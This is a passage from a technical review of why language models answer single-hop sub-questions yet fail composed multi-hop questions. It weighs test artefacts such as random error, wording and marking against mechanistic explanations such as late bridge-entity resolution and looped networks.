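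*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a broader set of tests from September 2026 ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought). On the n-hop lookup task, Astra answered all 1,000 items correctly, with chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The task's name suggests that the model follows links supplied in the prompt, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with its tables, so the perfect score shouldn't be read as ten-hop recall of stored facts. Filler did help Astra on competition mathematics, where 500 tokens of counting raised its accuracy by about 12 points from 77%.

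### How much written reasoning helps

On SOCRATES, written reasoning almost closed the gap. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success rate on composed questions whose facts it knew rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it explained its steps before answering. There were almost no questions that it could answer directly but not with written reasoning. The type of bridge entity also mattered much less when it reasoned in writing.

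Writing down the bridge entity seems to be what helps. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step but only internally, and pointed out which intermediate fact to use, its success rate was 6.1%, no better than without the instruction. When it reasoned in writing, 96% of its failures came from writing the wrong bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues also found that leading models answered more two-hop questions correctly with written reasoning than without it.

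Reasoning models, trained to write at length before they answer, did less well than one might expect on Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which answered without that step. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways, so written reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. The remaining gaps may not all be failures of reasoning, because a model that picks an unexpected antonym is marked wrong however carefully it reasons, and because the researchers capped the reasoning at 2,000 tokens.

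Written reasoning helps most when the only difficulty is keeping track of a fact, and less when the steps call for different kinds of thinking. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tests models on practical problems with one commonsense step and one arithmetic step. On average, models got both steps right for 80% of the problems when asked each step separately, but solved only 51% of the whole problems, even though they wrote out their reasoning. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for ordinary ones.

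*AgentCoMa* reports this as a gap of 29%, the difference between the two percentages. The compositionality gap as defined above has to be larger. It would be smallest if a model got both steps right on every whole problem it solved, and even then the model would have failed 29 out of every 80 problems where it got both steps right, or about 36%. In most of the failures on whole problems, the model got both steps right, so a lack of skill at the individual steps was not the main cause. One possible cause is that the model has to notice that a whole problem calls for common sense, whereas a separate question about that step makes this obvious.

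Results in mathematics are similar, but they also show that marking errors can easily be mistaken for failures to combine steps. Wang and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the problems they selected fell into a strict "composition gap", meaning that the model was still marked wrong when given the steps and their answers. They had GPT-5.5 review these cases, and it attributed 22% to 29% of them to marking errors, such as a correct answer that the program couldn't read or an incorrect reference answer. Without those cases, the range was 24% to 37%.

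Even that may be too high. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, 18 problems that they had judged to be genuine failures of a small model, along with the steps and their answers. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. Marking by hand also turned up wrong reference answers for five of the 18 problems and a wrong answer to an intermediate step in another.

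At least one failure to combine steps looks real. Qwen3-8B solved both steps separately in all eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given both answers. The problem was solvable, since gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

### Supplying the sub-questions

In the studies so far, the model had to find the steps itself, but Meng and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt supplies the steps. They used questions that come with two documents, one for each hop, and translated the questions and documents from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They discarded every question that any of their models could answer without both documents, which removes the easiest shortcuts. Most of their results are for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

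Their 18% figure is for Chinese questions with Chinese documents, and the equivalent for English is 14%. Both are shares of wrong answers rather than compositionality gaps, but we can use them to estimate the gaps if we treat the model's F1 on the composed questions (56 in English, 32 in Chinese) as roughly the percentage it got right. When the model answered a composed question correctly, it also got both sub-questions right 88% of the time in English and 80% in Chinese. That makes the gap about 11% in English and 32% in Chinese. These estimates are approximate because F1 gives credit for partly right answers, but they differ between the languages by much more than the 14% and 18% figures do.

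When at least one document was in a different language from the question, the share of these errors fell for every language except Russian, for instance from 18% to 8% in Chinese. However, answers often got worse, mainly when the document containing the final answer was in another language. Averaged over the models tested, this lowered F1 by 8.5 points, while changing the language of the first-hop document lowered it by less than one point.

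The models often failed to answer the first sub-question after answering the composed question correctly. For Chinese questions with documents in other languages, this happened in 33% of the composed questions that Gemma answered correctly. Meng and colleagues measured how much the probability of the right answer fell as they deleted words from each document. The first-hop document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and it usually mattered more when the model missed the first sub-question than when it got everything right. In the former cases, adding documents on topics similar to the first-hop document also hurt the model's answers more than adding unrelated ones did. This is further evidence that a model can use the first-hop document even when it answers the first sub-question wrong.

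The opposite failure occurs when the model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the composed question wrong. To repair it, the researchers first had the model answer the sub-questions in turn to reach a chain answer. They then showed it both sub-questions with its answers and asked the composed question again. Its average F1 on these questions rose from 7.2 to 39.8. Asking it to think step by step, without supplying the sub-questions, helped less.

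The researchers had selected questions the model got wrong, so almost any change of prompt would probably have corrected a few answers. Thinking step by step produced a smaller gain, which suggests that the sub-questions helped beyond this effect. The supplied sub-questions also helped more than written reasoning alone on the full set of questions, where the model hadn't necessarily known both parts.

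Oddly, the score didn't rise further. The answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the composed question, and it was already in the prompt by the last stage, so a model that copied it should have scored close to 100. Replacing the model's own sub-answers with the correct ones made little difference, so wrong sub-answers can't be the main reason. The model may have changed its answer when the prompt repeated the composed question. It may also have given an acceptable answer in different words or in the wrong language, which F1 would penalize. If so, some of the failures the researchers set out to repair were not failures to combine facts.

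## Explanations that lie in the test itself

A model that always combines two facts correctly can still get both sub-questions right and the multi-hop question wrong. The cause may be chance, the questions, the passages or the marking. A mismatch is weak evidence of how a model reasons until the tester has accounted for these causes.

### Random error

Suppose that a model recalls any given fact correctly 90% of the time and combines whatever it recalls without fault. If the two recalls in a composed question succeed or fail independently, it gets the question right with probability

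0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The model's compositionality gap is therefore 19%, although nothing is wrong with its ability to compose. The gap counts only questions whose sub-questions the model answered correctly, but this restriction doesn't remove the error. The model has to recall both facts again for the composed question, and its earlier success doesn't make it more likely to recall them.

The result is different if the errors are fixed. A model that always recalls 90% of facts and never recalls the rest also scores 90% on single-hop questions, but its gap is zero, because the missing facts drop out when the tester selects questions with both parts right. Real models are probably somewhere in between. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of recalling the two facts in a question, random error alone produces

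gap = 1 − mean(*p*₁²*p*₂²) / mean(*p*₁*p*₂),

where each mean is over all the questions in the test. The squares appear because the model has to recall each fact twice, once for the sub-question and once for the whole.

To explain the largest gaps, random error would have to be common. For GPT-3's gap of 40%, each recall would have to fail about 23% of the time. Longer chains provide another test of this explanation. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) on chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, with written reasoning switched off. They counted a chain only if the model answered every single-hop question in it correctly. The models then got 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right, but at most 12% of four-hop questions. If each recall failed at random at a constant rate, the success rate on four hops would be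 the square of the rate on two. For the best model that predicts 41%, far more than 12%, so random error can't explain all of its failures. For the weakest it predicts 14%, so random error is harder to rule out.

The most direct control is to ask every question many times, then compare the success rate on the multi-hop question with the product of the success rates on its sub-questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked each question eight times. They counted a fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions about it, with two wordings in each direction. This is much stricter than a single attempt, but it still leaves room for random error. A model that recalls each of two facts 60% of the time would pass on both but answer the composed question correctly only 36% of the time.

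By contrast, a model with an 81% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight attempts in fewer than two of every million runs of eight. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for why Qwen3-8B failed a maths problem eight times out of eight after Wang and colleagues had given it the answers to both steps.

Repeating a question reveals nothing if the model always returns its most probable answer, since it will make the same slip every time. The tester has to reword the question or let the answers vary. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from a model's varying answers to one question from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first kind, so a test of 20 questions remains imprecise however often the tester asks them. Repetition was still worthwhile on MATH500, a set of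 maths problems, where the first kind was usually at least twice as large as the second when comparing two models.

A cruder check works even with one attempt per question. If random error is the only fault, the model should answer the full question correctly about as often as it gets both parts right, because both require recalling the same two facts. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) uses a similar baseline for pairs of grade-school maths problems in which the answer to the first is a number in the second. The expected accuracy on a pair is *S*₁ × *S*₂, where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the model's accuracies on the first and second problems, and only a shortfall from this product counts as a gap. When the two parts of a question tend to be easy or hard together, the observed share of questions with both parts right is a better baseline than the product.

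By this check, random error can't explain the results of *AgentCoMa*, where models got both steps right far more often than the whole question. But on Bamboogle, the same models got both steps right for 53% of questions and the whole question right for 52%. The compositionality gap could still have been as high as 18%, because slightly under a fifth of the failures occurred with both steps right. The models made up for those failures by correctly answering other questions where they had missed a step. Both random error and shortcuts would produce this pattern.

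### Lucky answers to the parts

A model can also get a sub-question right without knowing the fact. The multi-hop question then goes into the "both parts right" group, but the model probably gets it wrong, and the result looks like a failure to combine two known facts.

Guessing the right answer is easiest when the second sub-question lists the candidates. Suppose a model has learned the first fact for 500 questions and the second fact for 300 of those. For the other 200, it guesses among four candidates and gets about 50 right, so it answers both sub-questions correctly for 350 questions. Even if it correctly answers all 300 whole questions for which it has learned both facts, it will miss most of the other 50. Its gap, the share of the 350 whole questions it misses, will be about 11% if it guesses again among the same four candidates and 14% if it gets none of the 50 right.

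The results of Jiang and colleagues fit this explanation. The second sub-question lists the candidates in conjunction questions but not in composition questions. UnifiedQA answered 63% of the second sub-questions correctly for conjunctions and 39% for compositions, while RAG answered 79% and 61%. The two types of question differ in other ways too, so the list may not account for the whole gap.

One control is to ask the second sub-question without the list. Another is to remove the key name from a sub-question, as Yang and colleagues did with composed questions. If the model still answers correctly, its answer is not evidence that it knows the fact.

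Some tests report only average accuracy on single-hop questions, which can also overstate how well a model knows the facts used in multi-hop questions. *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) traces two-hop failures to unreliable recall of single facts, especially the well-connected facts that chains depend on. The system is a memory for a database of facts rather than a language model, but any model can have good average accuracy and still recall those facts poorly.

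When a model is given passages to read, testers often edit them to check for shortcuts, but the edits can create new ones. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a related task, where a system judges whether a set of passages contains the whole chain of evidence for an answer. To break the chain, they renamed the bridge entity in the second passage only. They then scored each passage separately by how probable its wording was under a language model. These scores could not reflect whether the passages connected, but they ranked the original set above the broken one in 99.7% of 2,214 HotpotQA pairs, presumably because the edited text looked odd.

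Deleting a passage is easier to detect from surface features than renaming a bridge entity. A simple classifier that used features such as the words shared with the question picked out sets with a missing hop 92% of the time, compared with 57% for sets with a renamed bridge entity.

As a control, Han and colleagues renamed the bridge entity in both passages, which changes the text but keeps the chain intact. A system that follows the chain should react when the chain breaks, but not when only the name changes. All the systems they tested also reacted to the renaming. Tests that compare a model's answers before and after an edit to the passages need the same control.

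### Unequal information

The second sub-question names the bridge entity, while the composed question leaves the model to find it. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports how much naming the entity helped a model with an added memory into which the researchers had written new facts. The model answered 13 of 50 two-hop questions correctly, and 27 of 50 when the prompt named the bridge entity. So part of the difficulty was finding that entity while answering the composed question, although the model still failed 23 questions even when given the entity.

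To equalise the information, the tester can state the first fact in the prompt and then ask the composed question. In the beer example, the prompt would say that Modelo makes Corona Light in Mexico before asking who was president of that country in 2011. If the model answers correctly, it can take the second step when the prompt gives it the bridge entity, and the original failure came before that step.

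Detkov and colleagues put all the facts in the prompt. They gave every entity an invented name, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and added 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the models had to follow the right chain from its start. All three models then got every two-hop question right, compared with 37% to 64% from memory. The models can therefore join two facts when both are in the prompt, but they do so much less reliably when they also have to recall the facts. Whether that counts as a failure to compose is partly a matter of definition.

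A test can also supply different passages with the composed question than with its sub-questions. Jiang and colleagues gave RAG extra passages with the composed questions, while Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their models the same passages for all three questions. Extra passages can lower accuracy. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that on three-hop questions, fetching new passages for every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1%, while fetching them only for the hops that seemed to need them raised it by 2.1%. The study attributes the loss to unnecessary passages that misled later steps. On two-hop questions, however, fetching passages for every hop worked better.

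*AgentCoMa* directly tests whether length explains why models do worse on whole problems than on sub-questions. The arithmetic sub-questions were already about as long as the whole problems, so the researchers lengthened the commonsense sub-questions by adding the numbers that only the arithmetic step needs. Most models, especially the smaller ones, did somewhat worse on the longer versions, but the drop was moderate compared with the drop on the whole problems, so length explains at most a little of the gap.

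### Wording

A composed question usually nests one description inside another, and a model may know both facts but misread the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) wrote 20 two-hop chains on very well-known facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and tested three small models on them. Each composed question had more than one phrasing. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20.

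| Model | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Whole, first phrasing | Whole, second phrasing | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 9 |

The models knew nearly every fact but answered only 55% to 70% of the whole questions correctly. Gemma got the same score with both phrasings, but it answered 9 questions correctly with both and another 4 with only one. Its gap is therefore 45% with either phrasing alone, 35% if one correct answer is enough, and 55% if both answers must be correct. Wording clearly matters for some of these questions, but it doesn't explain the 7 that Gemma got wrong both times, unless both phrasings were hard to read.

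The figures are imprecise because there are only 20 chains. A score of 12 is compatible with a true success rate between about 40% and 80%.

The models typically erred by answering with the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. The model may have found the bridge entity and stopped, or it may have misread the question as asking for the country. A third phrasing might help to distinguish these explanations, especially one that puts the steps in order ("*Hamlet* is set in a certain country. What is that country's capital?").

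Wording may also affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines what models do when the prompt contradicts a memorised fact, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. Rephrasing the question or adding unrelated prose could substantially change how much a model relied on its memory. In a test with passages, a model might therefore answer the sub-question from the passage and the composed question from memory, and its answers would conflict if the two sources disagree.

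The usual control is to ask each question in several phrasings. Supplying the facts in the prompt also helps, because a model that can't follow the nested wording should still fail. Detkov and colleagues' models answered every two-hop question correctly when given the facts, so the two-hop wording did not cause their failures from memory. Yavuz's models are much smaller and could give a different result on the same test.

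### Parts that don't add up to the whole

Correct answers to the sub-questions must determine the answer to the composed question, and some published decompositions don't meet this condition. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the composed question asks who was the leader of France "from 1979 until 2012", and the second sub-question asks whether Nicolas Sarkozy or François Hollande started his tenure after 1979. The reference answer is Sarkozy, but Hollande also took office after 1979, so a model that correctly names both men gets no credit. The composed question is also flawed, because nobody led France for all of those years.

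Another sub-question in the same dataset, about Felipe Calderón, has an ambiguous date. It reads "Who is Mexico's president right now 2011?", so a model could reasonably answer for either 2011 or the present.

A decomposition can also omit something needed to answer the whole question. Wang and colleagues told their models each intermediate step of a maths problem and tested them on those steps. They withheld the final step, which combines the results, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model can therefore pass every tested step and still fail the problem because the last step is hard in itself. When the researchers examined 100 problems that one model never solved, they also found that some lists of steps lacked a necessary step.

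Another test by Detkov and colleagues shows how to check whether an extra condition could explain a model's errors. They gave three models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points. The models named a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The two-step question adds the condition that the point must not be the starting point or one of its neighbours. Each point had three connections on average, so two random steps would lead back to the start about a third of the time. The models failed at least 60% of the time, so overlooking the condition could account for only some of their errors.

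It is hard to say how common faulty decompositions are. *PRISM* (2025) describes a question-answering system that splits questions automatically. In a hand check of 100 of its failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, only 8 came from bad decompositions. The share could be much higher among the small and unusual group of questions where a model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the full question wrong. Xie and colleagues warn that poor sub-questions may have affected Tang and colleagues' results, although people had corrected those sub-questions.

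Madhwal and colleagues had people check every decomposition, and removed questions that were ambiguous or whose answers change over time. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) automates similar checks. It uses an independent language model to split each composed question back into single-hop questions, and keeps the question only if these match the facts used to build it. Another model rejects any question with more than one valid answer, such as a request to name a country associated with a person.

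People's answers provide a further control, which also covers wording. On *AgentCoMa*, untrained people got the whole problem right 83% of the time and both parts right 79% of the time. If the whole problems had been ambiguous or much harder than their parts, people should have done worse on them too. The two figures are only roughly comparable because different people answered the parts and the whole, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 90% on both parts and 73% on the whole, so it clearly has some difficulty that people don't.

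### Marking

Exact match rejects "Nashville, Tennessee" when the reference answer is "Nashville". Xie and colleagues found this example when they marked 676 HotpotQA questions by hand. On the composed questions, their T5 model scored 91.3% when marked by hand and 70.3% by exact match. Their BART model scored 88.3% and 66.0%. So exact match rejected roughly a quarter of the correct answers.

Rejecting correct answers can create a false gap. Suppose that a model always answers both sub-questions and the whole question correctly, and that exact match rejects 23% of its answers, as it did with T5's correct answers. If each rejection were independent, the model would have an apparent gap of 23%. The real effect is usually smaller, because the second sub-question and the whole question share a reference answer. If the model writes "Nashville, Tennessee" for both and exact match rejects it, the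 question is left out of the "both parts right" group. The false gap comes only from questions where the model words the two answers differently. For DFGN, Tang and colleagues' partial match reduced the gap from 18% to 10%.

Marking affects chain answers as well. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) examined 50 chain answers that exact match had counted as wrong. In 42% of these, the fault was in the reference, which typically lacked an acceptable version of the name, such as "Kevin Pollak" for "Kevin Elliot Pollak". Another 40% came from an error in an earlier step, and only 18% from an error in the last step. The reference could easily omit an acceptable answer in Yavuz's test too. One question there asks which country contains the city where the Beatles formed, and the reference answer is "England", although "the United Kingdom" is also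 correct.

Using a language model as the marker reduces these errors but introduces others. Of 997 responses to maths problems, GPT-5.5 accepted 12.7% that Wang and colleagues' marking program had rejected. The researchers reviewed 34 of the disagreements without knowing which marker had given which verdict. In about two-thirds, the program had been too strict or the reference answer was wrong. In the rest, GPT-5.5 had been too lenient, mostly by giving credit for unfinished work. The safest control is to mark a sample of the mismatches by hand, since marking errors do the most damage there.

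Strict marking can also penalise one way of training more than another. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching new facts to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on repetitions of the same statement of each fact scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. For models trained on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. The pattern held for questions that required the models to combine facts, so strict marking would have counted many approximately right answers from the first group as failures to combine facts.

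### Training on one kind of question

A model trained only on multi-hop questions, or only on sub-questions, may do badly on the other kind because its form is unfamiliar. This happened to Jiang and colleagues' models when they were trained on sub-questions alone. Such a model has a large gap between its scores on the two kinds, and much of that gap reflects its training.

Training can also have the reverse effect and make a model look as if it relies on shortcuts. Xie and colleagues trained their models only on composed questions, to avoid teaching them anything new through the sub-questions. Marked by hand, T5's answers were right for 91% of the composed questions but only about 83% of the sub-questions, which should have been easier. Unfamiliarity with sub-questions is one possible reason, along with shortcuts and any flaws in the sub-questions. Where unfamiliarity is the cause, the model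 answers both sub-questions correctly less often, and more of its correct answers to composed questions come with a wrong sub-answer.

Fine-tuned models can be trained on both whole questions and sub-questions to see whether the mismatch remains. This control is harder to apply to general-purpose language models because their training text is rarely public. *AgentCoMa* instead uses a model's word-by-word predictions to estimate how closely a text resembles what the model saw in training. By this measure, the whole problems were less familiar than either kind of sub-question. *AgentCoMa* suggests that this contributes to the gap, but the measure doesn't show how much. A tester could measure how far the gap shrinks after putting worked examples of both whole problems and sub-questions in the prompt, or after fine-tuning the model on similar problems.

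### Matching explanations to controls

Random error or strict marking could each produce a gap of 10% to 20%, which is about the size of the gap in most of the fine-tuned models trained on composed questions. Those gaps are therefore weak evidence that the models have difficulty combining facts. The gaps in *AgentCoMa* and *ImplicitHop* are too large for either to explain, and the controls in those papers rule out several other explanations.

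| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Ask each question many times and let the answers vary | The success rate on the whole is close to the product of the rates on the parts |
| Lucky or shortcut answers to the parts | Ask the parts without a list of candidates, or with the key name removed | Right sub-answers disappear without the list, or survive without the name |
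| Unequal information | State the first fact before asking the whole, and give every question the same passages | The gap shrinks |
| Wording | Ask the whole in several phrasings, and again with both facts in the prompt | Success depends on the phrasing, or the model fails even with the facts in the prompt |
| Parts that don't add up to the whole | Check each decomposition, and have people answer the parts and the whole | The check finds several valid answers or a missing condition, or people show a gap too |
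| Marking | Mark a sample of the mismatches by hand | Many mismatches disappear |
| Training on one kind of question | Train on both kinds, or put examples of both in the prompt | The gap shrinks |

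## Explanations that lie in how the network stores and combines facts

The mismatches that remain after a tester has controlled for chance, wording and marking have to come from the model itself. One possible cause is that a transformer runs its layers in a fixed order. By the time it has found the bridge entity, it may already have passed the layers that store the second fact.

A transformer is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Each token (a word or part of a word) enters at the bottom as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to that vector, and a small network adds information stored in the layer's own weights. The last token's vector at the top of the stack determines the next token. While the model computes that next token, information moves only upward, and each layer has its own weights, so layer 20 can't look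 up a fact that is stored only in layer 5.

On the two-step account, a model completes "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" by first working out in its early layers that the performer is John Lennon, then using the resulting internal representation to look up his spouse in later layers. The sub-question "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" is easier because it contains the name, so the early layers can look up Yoko Ono directly. A model that stores this fact only in its early layers will answer both sub-questions correctly but the composed question wrongly. If it writes "John Lennon" first, its early layers can then process the name as input, which would explain why written reasoning closes most of the gap.

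### First hops that finish late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) looked for these two steps in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata and dropped those that a model could answer without the starting name or without the first relation. They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those in the compositionality gap, where it answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong.

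To find out what a vector represented, they copied it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe whatever is in a certain position. If the vector from the end of "the performer of *Imagine*" produced a description of John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as found. This happened for 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions, depending on the model, and for 41% to 78% of the failures, so the models often answered incorrectly even after finding the bridge entity. As expected, the bridge entity also appeared before the final answer. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the question around layer 17.

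Biran and colleagues suggest that many failures happen because the model finds the bridge entity too late. In four of the six models, the bridge entity first appeared later in failures than in correct answers, but the average delay was at most about three layers. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in failures. These differences are too small and inconsistent to explain much.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This method, which they call back-patching, lets the early layers process a result that the model normally computes only after they have run. For 32% to 66% of the failures, at least one such insertion produced the right answer.

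Those percentages overstate the repair, because the researchers counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. With so many attempts, some right answers could come from luck, and some of the original failures could be random errors that asking again would also fix. But the successes followed a pattern. When the researchers patched the last token in Llama 2 13B, the insertions that worked mostly moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, as one would expect if the model needed another pass through its lower layers.

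### Which facts a small transformer can combine

Nobody knows exactly how a large pretrained model learned each of its facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols. Their data had 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, and the model trained on all 40,000 of the resulting single facts.

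The model also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers, but these used only 95% of the facts. In the table, those facts are "practised", and the other 2,000 are "isolated" because the model saw them only on their own. The researchers then tested the model on new two-hop questions with each combination of practised and isolated facts. The last column gives the results for a modified, "looped" network.

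| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| isolated | practised | over 80% | 97% |
| practised | isolated | about 0% | 97% |
| isolated | isolated | about 0% | 84% |

The standard network had learned the isolated facts, so its compositionality gap was close to 100% whenever the second fact was isolated. An isolated first fact did much less harm.

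To explain this difference, Zhang and colleagues applied the network's final output step to vectors from its middle layers, a method called the logit lens. By layer 5, the vector at the first relation strongly predicted the bridge entity. They then replaced that vector with one from a different single fact that leads to the same entity. Early in training, the replacement usually made the network answer incorrectly. Later in training, the network still answered correctly, first with vectors from practised facts and then with vectors from isolated ones.

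These two improvements coincided with the network getting better at new questions that combined two practised facts and at new questions whose first fact was isolated. Random noise in the same position lowered accuracy, so the network was using the vector. The network had come to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, so the second step could work as usual even when the first fact had never been part of a composed question.

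However, the network looks up the second fact in lower layers when a question asks for it alone, and in upper layers when it is the second step of a two-hop question. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in three layers at a time. Blocking the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy on single facts but had almost no effect on two-hop questions. Blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Training on an isolated fact therefore doesn't cause the upper layers to store it.

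The researchers tested this explanation by training layers 6 to 8 directly on the isolated facts, using the network's internal vectors instead of the usual input. This extra training included no composed questions about those facts, yet accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question the network had failed on. It took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. This is stronger evidence than back-patching because the researchers knew which facts the upper layers lacked, and accuracy rose when they supplied them.

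### Running the same layers twice

A looped network uses the same layers more than once. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so a fact stored for the first pass is also available in the second. Sharing weights also brings the network's vectors into a common format. The researchers compared the vector for a bridge entity the network had inferred with the vector for the same entity when it appeared in the question. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one.

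Looping greatly reduced the failure but did not remove it. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped network scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were. Depth also mattered, as a looped network with only four layers scored about 10% on invented facts when both were isolated. An appendix lists the main looped network's score on the same test as 60% rather than 84%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

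*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast with a dataset of the same size. A four-layer network that ran once never learned to combine two isolated facts. It began to succeed when it ran twice, and learned faster when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer network does as much computation as four layers run twice, but it still failed. It found the bridge entity but could not complete the second hop, because its upper layers lacked access to the fact needed for that hop.

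*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a weaker benefit from plain looping. Accuracy improved but remained far from perfect, especially for facts that did not appear in the composed training questions. This may be partly because the networks trained on only about two composed questions for each practised fact, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### Changing the training data instead

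An ordinary transformer can also learn to combine isolated facts if the training data presents them differently. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an 8-layer network on a smaller set of 200 entities. They showed it each individual fact both in the usual form and with a meaningless placeholder in front, which shifted the fact to the positions that the second hop occupies in a composed question. The network eventually answered all the test questions about pairs of isolated facts.

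Even with the placeholder, the network failed if only the isolated facts appeared in the shifted form, and it failed on every kind of two-hop question if the training data contained no composed questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared form connects the isolated facts to the practised ones, so that what the network learned about combining the practised facts carries over to the isolated ones. With 2,000 entities, learning was slower and accuracy had not reached 100% when training stopped. Still, the result shows that the failure isn't a fixed limit of the architecture, at least in small networks.

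This conflicts with *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, which concludes that a network can combine facts without written steps only if it was exposed to composed facts in pretraining. That study tried nine ways of adding pretraining material about half of its invented people, and none helped with two-hop questions about the other half. But the friends and enemies of people in this second half were also in it, so every test question about them combined two isolated facts. The study therefore did not test an isolated first fact followed by a practised second fact, which worked for Zhang and colleagues. The results with looped networks and shifted facts also show that a network can combine two isolated facts under other conditions.

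Some results also suggest that the models weren't combining facts even for the exposed people. Sentences that named the bridge entity, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", left two-hop accuracy at 2%, while sentences that omitted the bridge entity raised it to 54%. This fits a model that learns to go directly from "Marcus Halloway's friend" to "Ashford" better than one that has to find Delia Crane first.

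The scores for the most successful mixture of formats suggest the same thing. The model answered 76% of the two-hop questions correctly, but only 60% of those for which it had answered both sub-questions correctly. If the two figures cover the same questions, the model was more accurate when it had got at least one sub-question wrong. No format raised accuracy on three-hop questions above 2%, even for exposed people.

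### New facts in larger models

The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned couldn't combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. The second result came from testing Llama 3 8B on 63 kinds of question, such as the release year of a fictional person's favourite programming language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the composed questions correctly, which is a gap of roughly 70%.

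The pattern resembles Zhang and colleagues' table. When only one fact was invented, it came first and was isolated, while pretraining may well have included text that used the real fact as the second step of a longer chain. When both facts were invented, the second was isolated too. The match is imperfect because Balesni and colleagues also trained their models on composed questions about other invented people, and this did not help with the test pairs.

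They also tested directly whether the models failed because facts were stored in the wrong order. If each fact ended up in a random layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half of the composed questions. They did no better than guessing. The researchers then forced the order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only its middle layers on the second. Accuracy on composed questions did not improve. This staged training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which weakens the test, but the result still counts against an explanation based on order alone.

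Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between how the model represents a name as an output and as an input. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay", while learning where Hay was born trains it to start from "Hay". Neither task makes the vector that produces "Hay" resemble the vector needed to look up Hay's birthplace.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggests that location and format both matter. They trained the upper half of their network on all the single facts, using the vectors that normally enter at the bottom. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but to only about 4% when both were. The upper layers now had the second fact, but when the first fact was also isolated, the network apparently did not produce the bridge entity in a form they could use. Shi found that storing an edited fact in a different way more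 than doubled accuracy on multi-hop questions, which also fits this kind of explanation.

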